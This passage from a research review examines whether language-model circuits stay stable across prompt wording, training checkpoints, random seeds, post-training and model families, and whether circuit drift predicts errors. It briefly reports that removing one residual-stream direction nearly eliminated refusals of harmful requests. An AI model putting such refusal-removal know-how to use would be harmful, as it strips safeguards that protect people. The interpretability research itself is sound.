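Edge-level transfer is a good first test if the circuits are about the same size and the researcher tests each one on the other's prompts. Circuits that both fail, as some did for variants of IOI, may use different mechanisms. Success in both directions is evidence against a difference large enough to affect accuracy, but only for the circuits in isolation. A low agreement score between circuits is weaker evidence of different mechanisms, because Mahale found almost no agreement beyond chance between circuits for a single task when only the analysis varied.

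Removing components from the intact model gives stronger evidence. In the two-rule task, one removal damaged only copying and another damaged only memorised answers, which would be very unlikely if both rules used the same mechanism. The same experiment could be run on repetition. If removing head (8,12) stopped only natural repetition and removing head (10,2) stopped only in-context repetition, the case for two mechanisms would be much stronger. A null result would be harder to interpret, because other heads might compensate and natural repetition seems to depend on many heads.

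Interchange interventions can test a particular step if researchers make the swap before the model has computed its answer. For the copying task, they could swap what a Previous Token Head writes for a rare word with what it writes for a common one, and check whether the later heads now look for the other word. As with the S-Inhibition Heads in IOI, a failed swap wouldn't prove that the algorithms differ.

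Sometimes two proposed mechanisms predict different behaviour, so researchers can tell them apart without analysing circuits. For example, the clock and the pizza differ in how the distance between two numbers affects the model's behaviour. To test repetition, a researcher could change one word in the most recent copy of the passage. A model copying from its context should reproduce the changed word in the next copy, while one generating the passage afresh should tend to return to the original.

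## Does the same behaviour keep its circuit through training and retraining?

Unlike rewording a prompt, training changes a model's weights, so a circuit that researchers find in one version of a model may not exist in the next. Researchers have tested this by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during a single training run, by training the same architecture again from new random weights, and by training a finished model further with a different objective.

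Within a single run, the weights of head (4,6) change only slightly from one checkpoint to the next, so researchers can compare circuits head by head. If training restarts from new random weights, head numbers within a layer no longer correspond between runs. Head 2 might do in one run what head 6 did in another, and edge overlap would count this as a difference even if the two models worked identically.

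### Later checkpoints of one model

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

In Pythia-160M, some attention heads changed function during training. Head (4,6) began to act as a Name Mover Head after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Head (5,9) was the main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "12" when the input is "11". It lost this role towards the end of training, as head (11,0) took on more of it. The model's performance on the tasks did not fall when these heads changed.

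To test whether the algorithm changed too, Tigges and colleagues split the IOI circuit into three steps: detecting the repeated name, passing that information on through the S-Inhibition Heads, and choosing the name to output. For each step, they ablated the heads expected to carry it out and divided the damage by the damage from ablating every component that could have done the same job. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed steady once the circuit had formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

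This is good evidence that heads of the expected types kept producing much of the behaviour. But Tigges and colleagues identified those heads separately at every checkpoint, and with a share of 50%, other routes could have grown or shrunk substantially unnoticed. They also ran this test only on IOI. On another task, choosing a pronoun of the right gender, the circuit's components changed considerably even late in training.

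### A code model whose neurons keep changing

In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) looked at much smaller parts, the individual units inside MLP blocks called neurons. OpenCoder-1.5B has 147,456 of them. Wilam followed 169 Python constructs, such as the keyword "for" and the function "len", through 35 checkpoints between 4.19 billion and 2.03 trillion training tokens.

At each checkpoint, the measurement worked as follows:

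1. Generate prompts that use the construct normally, and others in which the same word appears outside its role, for example in a comment.
2. Calculate how much more strongly each neuron responds to the word in its normal role.
3. Call the 5% of neurons with the largest difference, 7,373 in all, the construct's carriers.
4. Repeat the procedure with newly drawn prompts to see how much the set changes when the model doesn't.

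Two sets of carriers from the same checkpoint shared about 84% of their members, so turnover of about 16% is noise. The table gives the median share of carriers that left the set, beyond that 16%.

| Training steps between checkpoints | Early reading | Late reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54% (from 4 billion tokens) | 19% (by 84 billion tokens) |
| 20,000–30,000 | 40% (from 84 billion tokens) | 30% (near the end) |
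| 50,000–100,000 | 53% (from 84 billion tokens) | 35% (near the end) |

Near the end of training, about 46% of a construct's carriers dropped out over 20,000–30,000 steps, and noise accounted for 16 of those percentage points. The change slowed, but by the last checkpoint it had not stopped for any of the 169 constructs.

The model's behaviour settled much earlier. Wilam measured the model's loss on tokens that Python's grammar determines in 16 constructs, such as the colon after "for x in y". Loss is low when the model gives the right token a high probability. From 84 billion tokens onward, 4% of the way through training, 20 of 24 loss curves stayed flat and the other four rose.

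The changing neurons also affected the output. At the end of training, removing the current carriers raised the loss by 0.40 nats (the unit of loss) more than removing random neurons did, equivalent to cutting the right token's probability by about a third. The difference was 0.25 nats at 84 billion tokens and 0.06 at the first checkpoint. But when Wilam removed the carriers found at 84 billion tokens from the final model, the extra loss was only 0.14 nats, which the test could not distinguish from no effect. By then, the behaviour apparently depended on other neurons.

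Of the neurons that left a construct's set, 57% returned later, compared with 17% of similar neurons that were outside the set at the same time. The whole set never reassembled. Wilam's best-supported explanation is that many sets of neurons can implement the same function and training moves the model among them. This would be the same redundancy found within a single trained model, appearing over the course of training.

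The turnover may not be a complete change of mechanism. Wilam selected carriers by how strongly they respond, not by their effect on the output. Removing them at the end did more damage than removing any of 320 random sets for only 8 of the 16 constructs, so some of the neurons that came and went may have contributed little. A smaller set chosen for its effects may be steadier. Wilam reports that Yao and colleagues found that the heads behind subject-verb agreement kept changing in Pythia after accuracy had settled, while the number of important neurons fell from 555 to a few dozen that largely persisted.

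The study also covers only one model and one training run. Wilam tested the method by adding artificial settling to the data. The method detected abrupt settling in 99% of cases but missed gradual settling that began at 1 trillion tokens or later. The carriers changed more slowly for every construct in a separate branch of training with a falling learning rate, which makes each update smaller. The mix of training data changed at the same time, so either change could be the cause.

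### Training again from a new seed

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models with different random seeds. They trained each two-, four- and eight-layer design 50 times and each twelve-layer design five times.

Because head numbers don't correspond between runs, the researchers matched heads by their attention patterns. They compared a head's patterns on 100 prompts with those of every head in the same layer of another run, and kept the most similar one. A head's stability is the similarity of its best match, averaged over the other runs. A value of 1 means that an identical pattern appears in every run.

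In an eight-layer model, stability averaged 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in eight- and twelve-layer models than in shallower ones. The twelve-layer models also trained on a different, larger dataset, so depth may not be the only reason.

The AdamW optimiser, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, also made heads in the deeper models more reproducible than plain Adam did, with almost no change in how well the models predicted text. Models trained in different ways can therefore predict text about equally well, even if one training method produces the same heads less reliably.

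The 0.70 figure is hard to interpret, though. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads have some similarity, and keeping only the best match raises the score further. Bali and colleagues also found that heads within an early or late layer resemble each other more than heads within a middle layer do. A head in the first layer therefore has many near-copies to match, and the dip in the middle layers may partly reflect more varied heads there. A better baseline would be a head's best-match score among unrelated heads in the same layer.

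A head's attention pattern is also only part of what it does, since two heads can attend to the same word and copy different information from it. Bali and colleagues report that the residual stream is more stable across seeds than the heads are, which would help explain why the models behave alike. But they used a different kind of similarity score for the residual stream than for the heads, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

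### Two heads or three?

Researchers can compare how many heads a task needs in different runs without matching individual heads between them. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared these counts for IOI in OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture from Stanford's Mistral project. The five Mistral models differ only in their seeds. All six models are 98.9–99.8% accurate on the task.

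He and colleagues measured interchange accuracy for sets of attention heads. They swapped the chosen heads' outputs at the last token between prompts that use the same two names but repeat a different one. Circuit size is the smallest number of heads needed for an interchange accuracy above 90%.

The tests covered all 144 heads singly and in all 10,296 pairs. In GPT-2 small, the smallest set that worked had three heads. In each of the five retrained models, exactly one pair worked.

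OpenAI's model was trained with a different recipe from the other five, so that difference can't be attributed to the seed. The five models that differ only in seed all need two heads at the 90% threshold. At 95%, some need two and others three.

Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, show a clearer effect of retraining. He and colleagues trained 30 of them to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All reached 100% accuracy, but ten needed two hidden units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

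Circuit size can also change within a run. At the 95% threshold, the circuit in one of the five GPT-2 models went from two heads to three and back to two over the last 250,000 of 400,000 training steps, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. However, He and colleagues searched only the 14 heads that mattered most at the end of training, so they could have missed a working pair of heads at an earlier checkpoint.

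Counting heads also doesn't identify the algorithm, and it exaggerates small differences. If the best pair succeeds 95.1% of the time at one checkpoint and 94.9% at the next, the circuit size rises from two to at least three. He and colleagues call such boundaries cliffs.

The same pattern appears in larger models. He and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on naming a country's capital. The three sizes compared here are all at least 99.9% accurate, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needs exactly two heads, while the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models each need exactly three.

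### What a claim about a circuit costs

Each swap either succeeds or fails, so checking whether a set of heads clears a threshold is like checking whether a coin is biased. The smaller the bias, the more tosses it takes. He and colleagues turn this into a general law for claims about mechanisms. If $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of confirming a false claim, the average number of experiments needed is at least

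$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

Here $D^*$ is the average information an experiment gives for distinguishing the real mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. If the two mechanisms would give the same results in every permitted experiment, $D^*$ is zero and no amount of data can settle the claim.

For the claim that at most $k$ heads are enough, $D^*$ depends on the best set of that size. If its success rate is $\mu$ and the threshold is $\tau$, then

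$$D^* = \mu\ln\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}$$

Suppose the best pair of heads succeeds 92% of the time, the threshold is 90% and the accepted risk is 5%. Then $D^*$ is about 0.00237 and $\ln 20$ is about 3.00, so confirming that two heads are enough takes at least about 1,260 interventions on average. If the pair succeeds only 91% of the time, its distance to the threshold is halved and the minimum roughly quadruples, to about 5,230.

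These figures are minimums. In tests on the six GPT-2 models and a recurrent network, the procedure from He and colleagues needed 3.5 to 19 times the minimum number of interventions, which would be roughly 4,400 to 24,000 for the pair at 92%.

One successful set of three heads proves that three are enough for a circuit, but showing that three is the minimum also requires testing every head and every pair. In the larger language models, this took about 1,000 interventions for the single heads and 100,000 to 300,000 for the pairs.

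Researchers more often measure success on a batch of prompts and accept the result. When He and colleagues tried this, it confirmed claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. This is presumably because, when many sets are compared, the one that looks best often does so by chance.

The law also affects how to interpret the circuit's change from two heads to three and back. With the 2,048 prompt pairs in that experiment, a success rate near 95% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. If the best pair of heads crossed the threshold by less than that, a different sample of prompts might show no change in circuit size.

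He and colleagues then tested whether they could predict the cost. Before running the experiments, they registered claims about seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, and 89% of the costs fell within the predicted ranges, which were meant to cover 80%.

### Further training with a different objective

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead starts with a text full of blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Developers can make one by further training an autoregressive model.

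*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two such pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 with its descendant Dream, and LLaMA-2 with DiffuLLaMA. Two of the four tasks, IOI and Greater-Than, depend only on earlier text. Countdown, in which the model must find a calculation that reaches a target number, depends on the whole answer, and infilling, in which it must supply a missing phrase, depends on text from both sides.

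For each task, they chose 500 prompts that both models in a pair answered correctly and kept each model's 1,000 highest-scoring edges. The table shows the number of shared edges, calculated from the reported overlaps, and the average layer of the computation, weighted by edge score.

| Task | Shared edges, Qwen and Dream | Average layer, Qwen to Dream | Shared edges, LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer, LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA |
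|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 324 | 17.5 to 20.4 | 162 | 18.2 to 19.8 |
| Greater-Than | 450 | 18.7 to 14.4 | 102 | 17.3 to 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 16.5 to 4.8 | 62 | 17.1 to 5.3 |
| Infilling | 367 | 13.7 to 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 to 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that further training keeps the inherited computation when it still suits the task and reorganises it when it doesn't. Shifts in the layers where the computation happens support this. It moves 9 to 12 layers earlier for Countdown and infilling but slightly later for IOI, with Greater-Than in between.

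The number of shared edges doesn't separate the tasks as clearly. Qwen and Dream share more edges on infilling than on IOI, even though the infilling computation moves ten layers. The number also depends heavily on which two models are compared. If edges are counted as they are in GPT-2 small, two random sets of 1,000 edges in models this large would share about one, so even the 16 shared edges for Countdown are more than expected by chance.

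On IOI, ablating the edges that Qwen and Dream share reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while ablating the same number of unshared edges left it at about 92%. The shared edges clearly matter, but they may have had higher scores to begin with, so comparing them with unshared edges of similar scores would be a fairer test.

Kong and colleagues describe these sets of edges as summaries, not complete circuits. They also note that the training data and the way the models produce answers changed along with the objective, so diffusion itself may not have caused the shift. For Countdown, both models were right on only about a fifth of the prompts, so the 500 are a rather select sample.

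Even when a model stays autoregressive, the training method can affect which components matter. Refusal, which many models learn after pretraining, is one example. He and colleagues found that removing a single direction from the residual stream nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests in five instruction-tuned models. But different components can influence whether a model refuses.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B on matched data with three methods: imitating example answers, imitating examples with written reasoning added, and learning to prefer some answers over others. In Llama, an attention head had the largest effect on refusal after plain imitation, while a late MLP block had the largest effect after training with reasoning. After preference training, the effect was spread over several MLP blocks. In Qwen, MLP blocks had the largest effects after all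 three methods.

Removing the attention head in Llama made the model refuse more, so the head had suppressed refusal. The fine-tuned models also differed in how well they resisted attempts to bypass their refusals, so their behaviour wasn't the same. Separating the effect of the method from chance would require several runs of each method with different seeds.

### Models from different families

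Models from different developers differ in data, architecture and seed at once. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested three models that each use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. All three rank the correct name above the incorrect one on at least 99.6% of IOI prompts.

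Xu identified heads by their attention patterns, using the types Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small, and ablated one type at a time. A different type mattered most in each model. Ablating the Previous Token Heads lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 percentage points, ablating the top S-Inhibition Heads lowered OLMo's by 32, and ablating the top Name Mover Heads lowered OLMoE's by 18. An answer counted as accurate only if the correct name was the model's most likely next token, which is a stricter test than ranking it above the other name.

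The Pythia result is unlikely to reflect general damage, because removing the same Previous Token Heads did not reduce Pythia's accuracy on Greater-Than. But the result is hard to reconcile with Tigges and colleagues' finding that Name Mover Heads and heads that suppress repeated names performed most of the final step in Pythia models of this size range. In Xu's test, removing the five heads most likely to be Name Mover Heads from Pythia 1B raised accuracy by 7 points.

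The two studies selected heads differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Tigges and colleagues required a head to behave as expected and affect the output, while Xu selected heads by attention alone. The late heads also seem to compensate for one another. When Xu removed the Name Mover and S-Inhibition Heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model favoured the wrong name on average.

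Xu reports that, across four tasks, no two of the twelve task-model combinations share both a main head type and an effect size. This is a weak criterion, because effect sizes will almost always differ. For example, OLMo and OLMoE both depend most on Previous Token Heads to recall which person lives in which city, but the drops are 32 and 38 points.

Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the correct name on only 57% of IOI prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% and He and colleagues at least 98.9%. A gap that large suggests a problem with the prompts or the scoring for that model. Xu tested only one model per family, so a difference between families could be one that a new seed would also produce. The study is a reason to check the roles of heads again in each new model, but it is weak evidence that any particular family solves IOI in its own way.

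## Does an unstable circuit predict unstable behaviour?

A model can keep giving correct answers while the circuit that produces them changes with the wording of the prompt or the stage of training. Someone who relies on those answers needs to know whether the change makes errors more likely on untested prompts.

### Warning sign or harmless redundancy?

A model that uses different circuits for different versions of a task may have learned several narrow methods instead of a general one. For example, it might recall the sums of small numbers from memory and add larger ones digit by digit. Both methods work on the numbers people have tested, but there may be others on which neither works. If so, a model whose circuits for a task differ more should make more errors on new prompts for that task, and anything that makes the circuits more alike should also reduce the errors.

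Drift could also be harmless. A network with many interchangeable paths can use different paths for different wordings without changing its answers. In that case, circuits that look different should still work on each other's prompts, and the difference between them should not predict errors. Spare paths, such as the Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, could even make a model more reliable.

The circuits for rare and common words in Pythia fit the harmless reading, because they largely work on each other's prompts. The two families of IOI circuits in GPT-2 small fit both readings. The families differ by more than noise, but Franco and colleagues traced only correct answers, so their data can't show whether the difference is related to errors.

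### A definition of circuit stability

Sun gives the warning reading a formal basis. He divides a task, such as adding two numbers, into subtasks, for example by the number of digits. In each subtask, every edge $e$ gets a score:

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the correct answer, $L$ is a measure of performance, $M$ is the full model and $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with edge $e$ ablated. The score is therefore the average change in performance from ablating that edge alone. The scores of all the edges form the soft circuit, which records how much each edge matters, rather than only which edges are included, as an ordinary circuit does.

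A function $K$ measures how similar two soft circuits are. Sun uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two circuits put the edges in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The soft circuits $c_s$ and $c_{s'}$ for two subtasks are $\alpha$-equivalent if $K(c_s, c_{s'}) \geq \alpha$. A model is $\varepsilon$-circuit stable on the whole task if

$$\inf_{S \in \mathscr{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim S}\big[K(c_s, c_{s'})\big] > \varepsilon$$

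Each $S$ is one way of dividing the task into subtasks, and $\mathscr{P}$ is the collection of divisions under study. A division's score is the average similarity between the soft circuits of two subtasks drawn at random according to how often they occur. The lowest score must exceed $\varepsilon$.

Rare subtasks hardly affect this measure, so a model can qualify as stable even if it uses quite different circuits for unusual inputs, where unexpected failures seem most likely. The two draws can also pick the same subtask, which raises the result because a subtask's similarity to itself is always 1. If three equally common subtasks have pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, their average is 0.60 but the definition gives 0.73, though the difference is small when there are dozens of subtasks.

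$\alpha$-equivalence isn't a true equivalence relation, because subtask A can be equivalent to B, and B to C, while the similarity between A and C falls below the threshold. Rank correlation also gives the order of the thousands of least important edges as much weight as the order of the important ones.

### Why a new method for every length must fail

The reason to expect instability to cause errors is clearest for parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. A model could learn to go through the string and switch between "odd" and "even" at each 1, which works for any length. A model that instead learned a separate method for each length would have to store every method in its weights. The weights can hold only a limited number of methods, but strings can be any length, so the model must fail at some length.

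Sun gives this argument informally. It holds if each method works only for its own length, but the failure might come only at lengths far beyond any that people use. Finding a different circuit for each length wouldn't establish that premise, because different edges can carry out the same procedure. Stability doesn't guarantee correct answers either, since a model that always answers "even" could be stable and wrong half the time.

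### Addition, Boolean logic and sports

In his first case study, Sun gave Gemma-2-2B addition problems with numbers of one to eight digits, divided into 64 subtasks by the length of each number. He used EAP-IG to find a soft circuit for each subtask and measured accuracy on 1,000 problems per subtask. With the threshold $\alpha$ at 0.6, the subtasks fell into about five groups, such as problems with equally long numbers and problems with a longer second number. With $\alpha$ at 0.4 there was only one group, and as $\alpha$ approached 1, every subtask became its own group. The number of circuits for addition therefore depends on the threshold.

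Because $a + b$ equals $b + a$, a model that had fully learned addition should do equally well whichever number is longer. Gemma did better when the first number was longer, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points, and its circuits for the two kinds of problem fell into different groups. Accuracy also dropped steeply between some neighbouring subtasks in different groups. Within a group it declined smoothly, and Sun fitted curves to two of the groups with an $R^2$ above 0.99. Each curve has three adjustable parameters and was fitted to about eight data points, so a close fit to a smooth decline isn't surprising.

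In these results, circuits and accuracy changed at some of the same boundaries. Sun says they correlate but gives no figure for the correlation across the 64 subtasks. The position of the longer number could affect both the circuit and the difficulty of the problem without either causing the other. A model that swapped the numbers before adding them would need extra edges for the swap, so a different circuit doesn't prove that the model ignores the rule.

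The second case study tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on evaluating Boolean expressions. In an expression with only "not" and a truth value, extra parentheses never change the result, so one circuit should be enough for both forms. But the circuits for expressions with and without parentheses differed significantly, and adding parentheses reduced accuracy by 40%.

Parentheses can change the value of an expression that also contains "and". For example, "not True and False" is false under the usual order of operations, but "not (True and False)" is true. The circuits again differed significantly with and without parentheses, but the model's accuracy was steadier and its answers were more consistent. The results were similar after Sun added "or".

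So unstable circuits accompanied failure in one case and relative success in two others. Sun concludes that instability is undesirable only where the task gives no reason to treat the inputs differently. That seems right, but it means that a researcher has to understand the task before they can tell whether instability is a problem.

In the third case study, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged whether sports statements were plausible, such as one in which a footballer scores a touchdown. Asking the models to write out their reasoning made them more accurate and their circuits more stable. However, Sun compared circuits from five random parts of the same dataset. The comparison therefore measures noise between repeated extractions, as he partly acknowledges, rather than drift between different kinds of prompt. Written reasoning also makes the output longer, so each edge score is based on more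 tokens. This might make the scores steadier even if the model's mechanism were no more consistent.

The paper's abstract says that circuit stability can predict aspects of generalisation, but none of the three studies includes a prediction made in advance. Sun could have measured the circuits for some subtasks, predicted where accuracy would fall, and then checked the prediction on problems he had set aside.

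### Judges that change their verdict with the format

Models that grade texts offer a more practical test, because their judgements can change when only the answer format changes. Feldhus and colleagues studied this in five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The models judged the grammar of a sentence, the quality of a response, how similar two sentences are, how positive a review is, and whether one sentence follows from another.

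For each task, they traced one circuit for ratings from 1 to 5 and another for labels such as "Yes" and "No", using the same texts. They call the shared part of the two circuits the Latent Evaluator and the parts that differ the Task Formatters. On their account, the model forms a stable judgement in the Latent Evaluator, and the Task Formatters then turn it into an answer unreliably.

The positions of the attention heads alone don't suggest a shared judgement followed by separate formatting. For grammar in Gemma-3-12B, the three shared heads are in layers 45 to 47, at the end of the network. Eight of the nine heads used only for ratings are much earlier, in layers 6 to 26. However, the shared MLP blocks may do the judging before then.

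Feldhus and colleagues also tested the account by intervention:

1. They stored the activations of the shared components while the model gave a text a high rating.
2. They ran the model on a yes-or-no prompt for the contrasting text, which it would normally answer negatively.
3. They replaced the shared components' activations with the stored ones and checked whether the answer became positive.

The table gives the share of cases in which it did. Figures in italics come from 26 pairs of prompts or fewer.

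| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Similarity | Reviews | Response quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | *100%* | 99.1% | 100% | 66.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | *91.7%* | 4.0% | 5.1% | 31.2% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | *25.0%* | 4.2% | not reported | 0% | *22.2%* |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.9% | 3.7% | 50.0% | 0% | *7.7%* |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 0.7% | 96.8% | 1.1% | *5.3%* |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the shared components clearly carry enough information to determine the verdict. In the other four models, transferring the activation pattern changed the answer in fewer than half of cases for 16 of the 19 combinations tested. Feldhus and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the formatters, which they think do not accept the transferred pattern. They acknowledge that the pattern could be specific to the rating format, but argue that other tests favour their explanation. In one, changing the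 activations along a single direction moved ratings on tasks where transferring the whole pattern had failed.

This test doesn't show that the difference between the circuits causes the conflicting verdicts. The researchers traced each circuit over a whole dataset, so the same two circuits cover both the texts that get matching verdicts and the texts that get conflicting ones. The difference between the circuits can't predict which texts will fall into which group. A more direct test would take only the conflicting cases and check whether the shared components represent the same judgement in both formats.

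### Rewording the judge's instructions

The paraphrase check in the same study covers Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on three tasks, with and without new labels in the prompt, such as "Input" instead of "Sentence". For entailment in Qwen2.5-7B, the 200-edge circuits for the original and the reworded instruction overlapped by 74.9%. Circuits from two halves of the data overlapped by 65–70%, and random sets of edges by less than 5%.

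The results for 100-edge circuits show how much this varies:

| Model and task | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed too | Two halves of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 67.6% | 50.0% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 59.6% | 31.6% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, entailment | 74.0% | 48.2% | 61.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 56.2% | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 59.4% | 45.6% | 77.2% |
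| Gemma-3-12B, entailment | 53.6% | 43.1% | 64.8% |

On average, rewording the instruction gives an overlap of 62%, close to the 65% for two halves of the data. But the halves contain different texts, and fewer than 100 pairs each, so their circuits should differ more than circuits for two wordings of the same texts. If rewording made no difference, its overlap should therefore be higher than the overlap between halves in the last column, but it was higher in only two of the six rows. The check rules out a large effect of rewording but not a moderate one.

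Renaming the labels lowered the average overlap to 42%. If drift is a warning sign of unstable behaviour, renaming the labels should also have changed the models' ratings more than a simple rewording did. The experiment could have tested this, but Feldhus and colleagues don't report whether the ratings changed in either version.

On entailment, circuits from two halves of the data overlapped by 64.8% in Gemma-3-12B but only 30.7% in the larger Gemma-3-27B. The researchers also favour a harmless explanation here, suggesting that the larger model has several equivalent paths and that each half of the data picks out different ones. The Gemma-3-27B circuits did recover nearly all of the rating signal, so their low overlap doesn't mean they worked badly. But the researchers didn't test the alternative paths against each other, so we don't know whether they are equivalent.

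### One extra word

Shimgekar and colleagues studied wrong answers and internal changes together. Adding a random word to the end of 900 questions on science, arithmetic and general knowledge reduced accuracy in all seven models, significantly in six. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy fell from 24.4% to 15.7%.

The models had to answer with a single token. When they could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant. Some of the drop may therefore come from the models continuing the odd text at the end of the prompt instead of answering the question.

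To study the internal changes, they traced attribution graphs in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They then compared the steadiest ("core") features with the most changeable ("variant") ones. The table shows the averages for the science questions. Influence is a feature's estimated contribution to the output.

| Added word | Core activation | Core influence | Variant activation | Variant influence |
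|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 3.404 | 0.051 | 0.856 |
| Polite | 0.168 | 2.483 | 0.106 | 0.999 |
| Random | 0.190 | 2.519 | 0.130 | 1.324 |
| Highly toxic | 0.172 | 2.580 | 0.134 | 1.458 |

The increases for variant features are statistically significant, but the decreases for core features are significant only for moderately and highly toxic words. All the differences are small, at most about a tenth of the standard deviation across features.

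Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the extra word diverts computation from stable reasoning to features sensitive to wording, which could explain the wrong answers. In support of this, random and highly toxic words raised the influence of variant features the most, and they also reduced accuracy the most in Gemma-2-2B.

But part of the increase follows from how the researchers chose the features, because features that respond to the added word will tend to count as variant. The most active features often matched that word. On the general-knowledge questions, the influence of variant features fell when the researchers added random words.

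Llama-3.2-1B is also hard to fit into the explanation. It was one of the three models with attribution graphs, but none of the added words changed its accuracy significantly. Qwen3-1.7B wasn't in the main accuracy test, so Gemma-2-2B is the only model with both attribution graphs and a clear drop in accuracy on that test.

The comparison also averages over questions, so the graphs may have changed just as much for questions the model still answered correctly as for those it now got wrong. Linking changes in the graph to changes in the answer would require adding the same word to many questions and checking whether the graph changed more when the answer did.

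### Does a circuit reveal more than the model's confidence?

Rewording a problem changes the correctness of a model's answer often enough that a reliable warning would be useful. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models (7 to 34 billion parameters) about 20 rewordings of each problem from three benchmarks. On average, 45.9% of the problems went from a right answer to a wrong one under at least one rewording. A single rewording has a smaller effect, which depends on the kind of rewording. Changing whitespace made 11.7% of correct answers wrong, while splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% wrong. Other language models checked that the rewordings kept the same answer, and no people verified those checks.

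Thakur and colleagues didn't trace circuits, but they found two simpler warning signs of unstable behaviour. The first is low confidence, which they measured as the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Rewordings turned 38.1% of correct answers wrong when the model's confidence in its original answer was low, compared with 18.5% when it was high. The kind of rewording also helps predict errors, because largely the same kinds caused the most errors across the eight models.

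Splitting a problem into several questions would probably change the circuit and also cause errors, so circuit drift would correlate with errors even if it had no predictive value of its own. To test whether it does, a study has to compare prompts that were reworded in the same way and that the model originally answered with similar confidence.

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) finds that models generalise better between arithmetic formats when the formats share more of a circuit, both across models and across individual problems. It also tests how well a problem's use of the model's numeric circuit predicts a correct answer, compared with entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty when it answers. Entropy predicted correctness as well or better, and clearly better for formats with less training data. But in all three formats,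 the circuit measure explained some variation in correctness that entropy did not.

This is the best evidence so far that circuits can reveal a risk of unstable behaviour that the model's uncertainty does not. The paper does not explain why the relationship holds or when it should fail. Its circuits are sets of units that respond to the problems, so the model could use the same units for two formats but run different algorithms. Entropy is also much easier to obtain, since a researcher can calculate it from the probabilities the model already produces when it answers.

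## What can a circuit-based explanation still claim?

Researchers can use the same circuit to support claims of different strength, from the claim that a set of edges can do a task by itself to the claim that language models in general do the task this way. The table ranks five such claims from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| These edges suffice | The circuit does the task on new prompts with only its own edges active | The intact model may not use them |
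| The model needs these edges | Removing them does more damage than removing comparable edges | Every other task may need them too |
| This is how the model does it on these prompts | Changing what the edges carry in the intact model changes the answer as the explanation predicts | Other prompts may take another route |
| This is how the model does the task | The explanation passes the same tests on every kind of prompt in a stated range | A retrained model may do it differently |
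| This is how models do it | The tests succeed across seeds, sizes and training data | Untested kinds of model may differ |

The top two rows are not strictly ordered, because neither claim implies the other. The three-edge IOI circuit gets 86.7% of prompts right by itself, yet GPT-2 small can still do the task without any one of those edges. Conversely, an MLP block that prepares every token for later layers may be necessary but unable to do any task alone.

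Researchers usually test whether a circuit is sufficient and necessary, as Li and Subramani (2026) note in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* But a phrase such as "the IOI circuit" suggests the much stronger claim that the circuit is how the model does the task.

### Needed for one task or for all of them?

Li and Subramani also tested whether circuits are consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples of a task. It is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit would. They studied five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions.

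For each model and task, they proceeded as follows:

1. Score every component on each of 1,000 prompts and keep the top 10% as that prompt's circuit.
2. Build the task's circuit from the components that appear in at least half of these.
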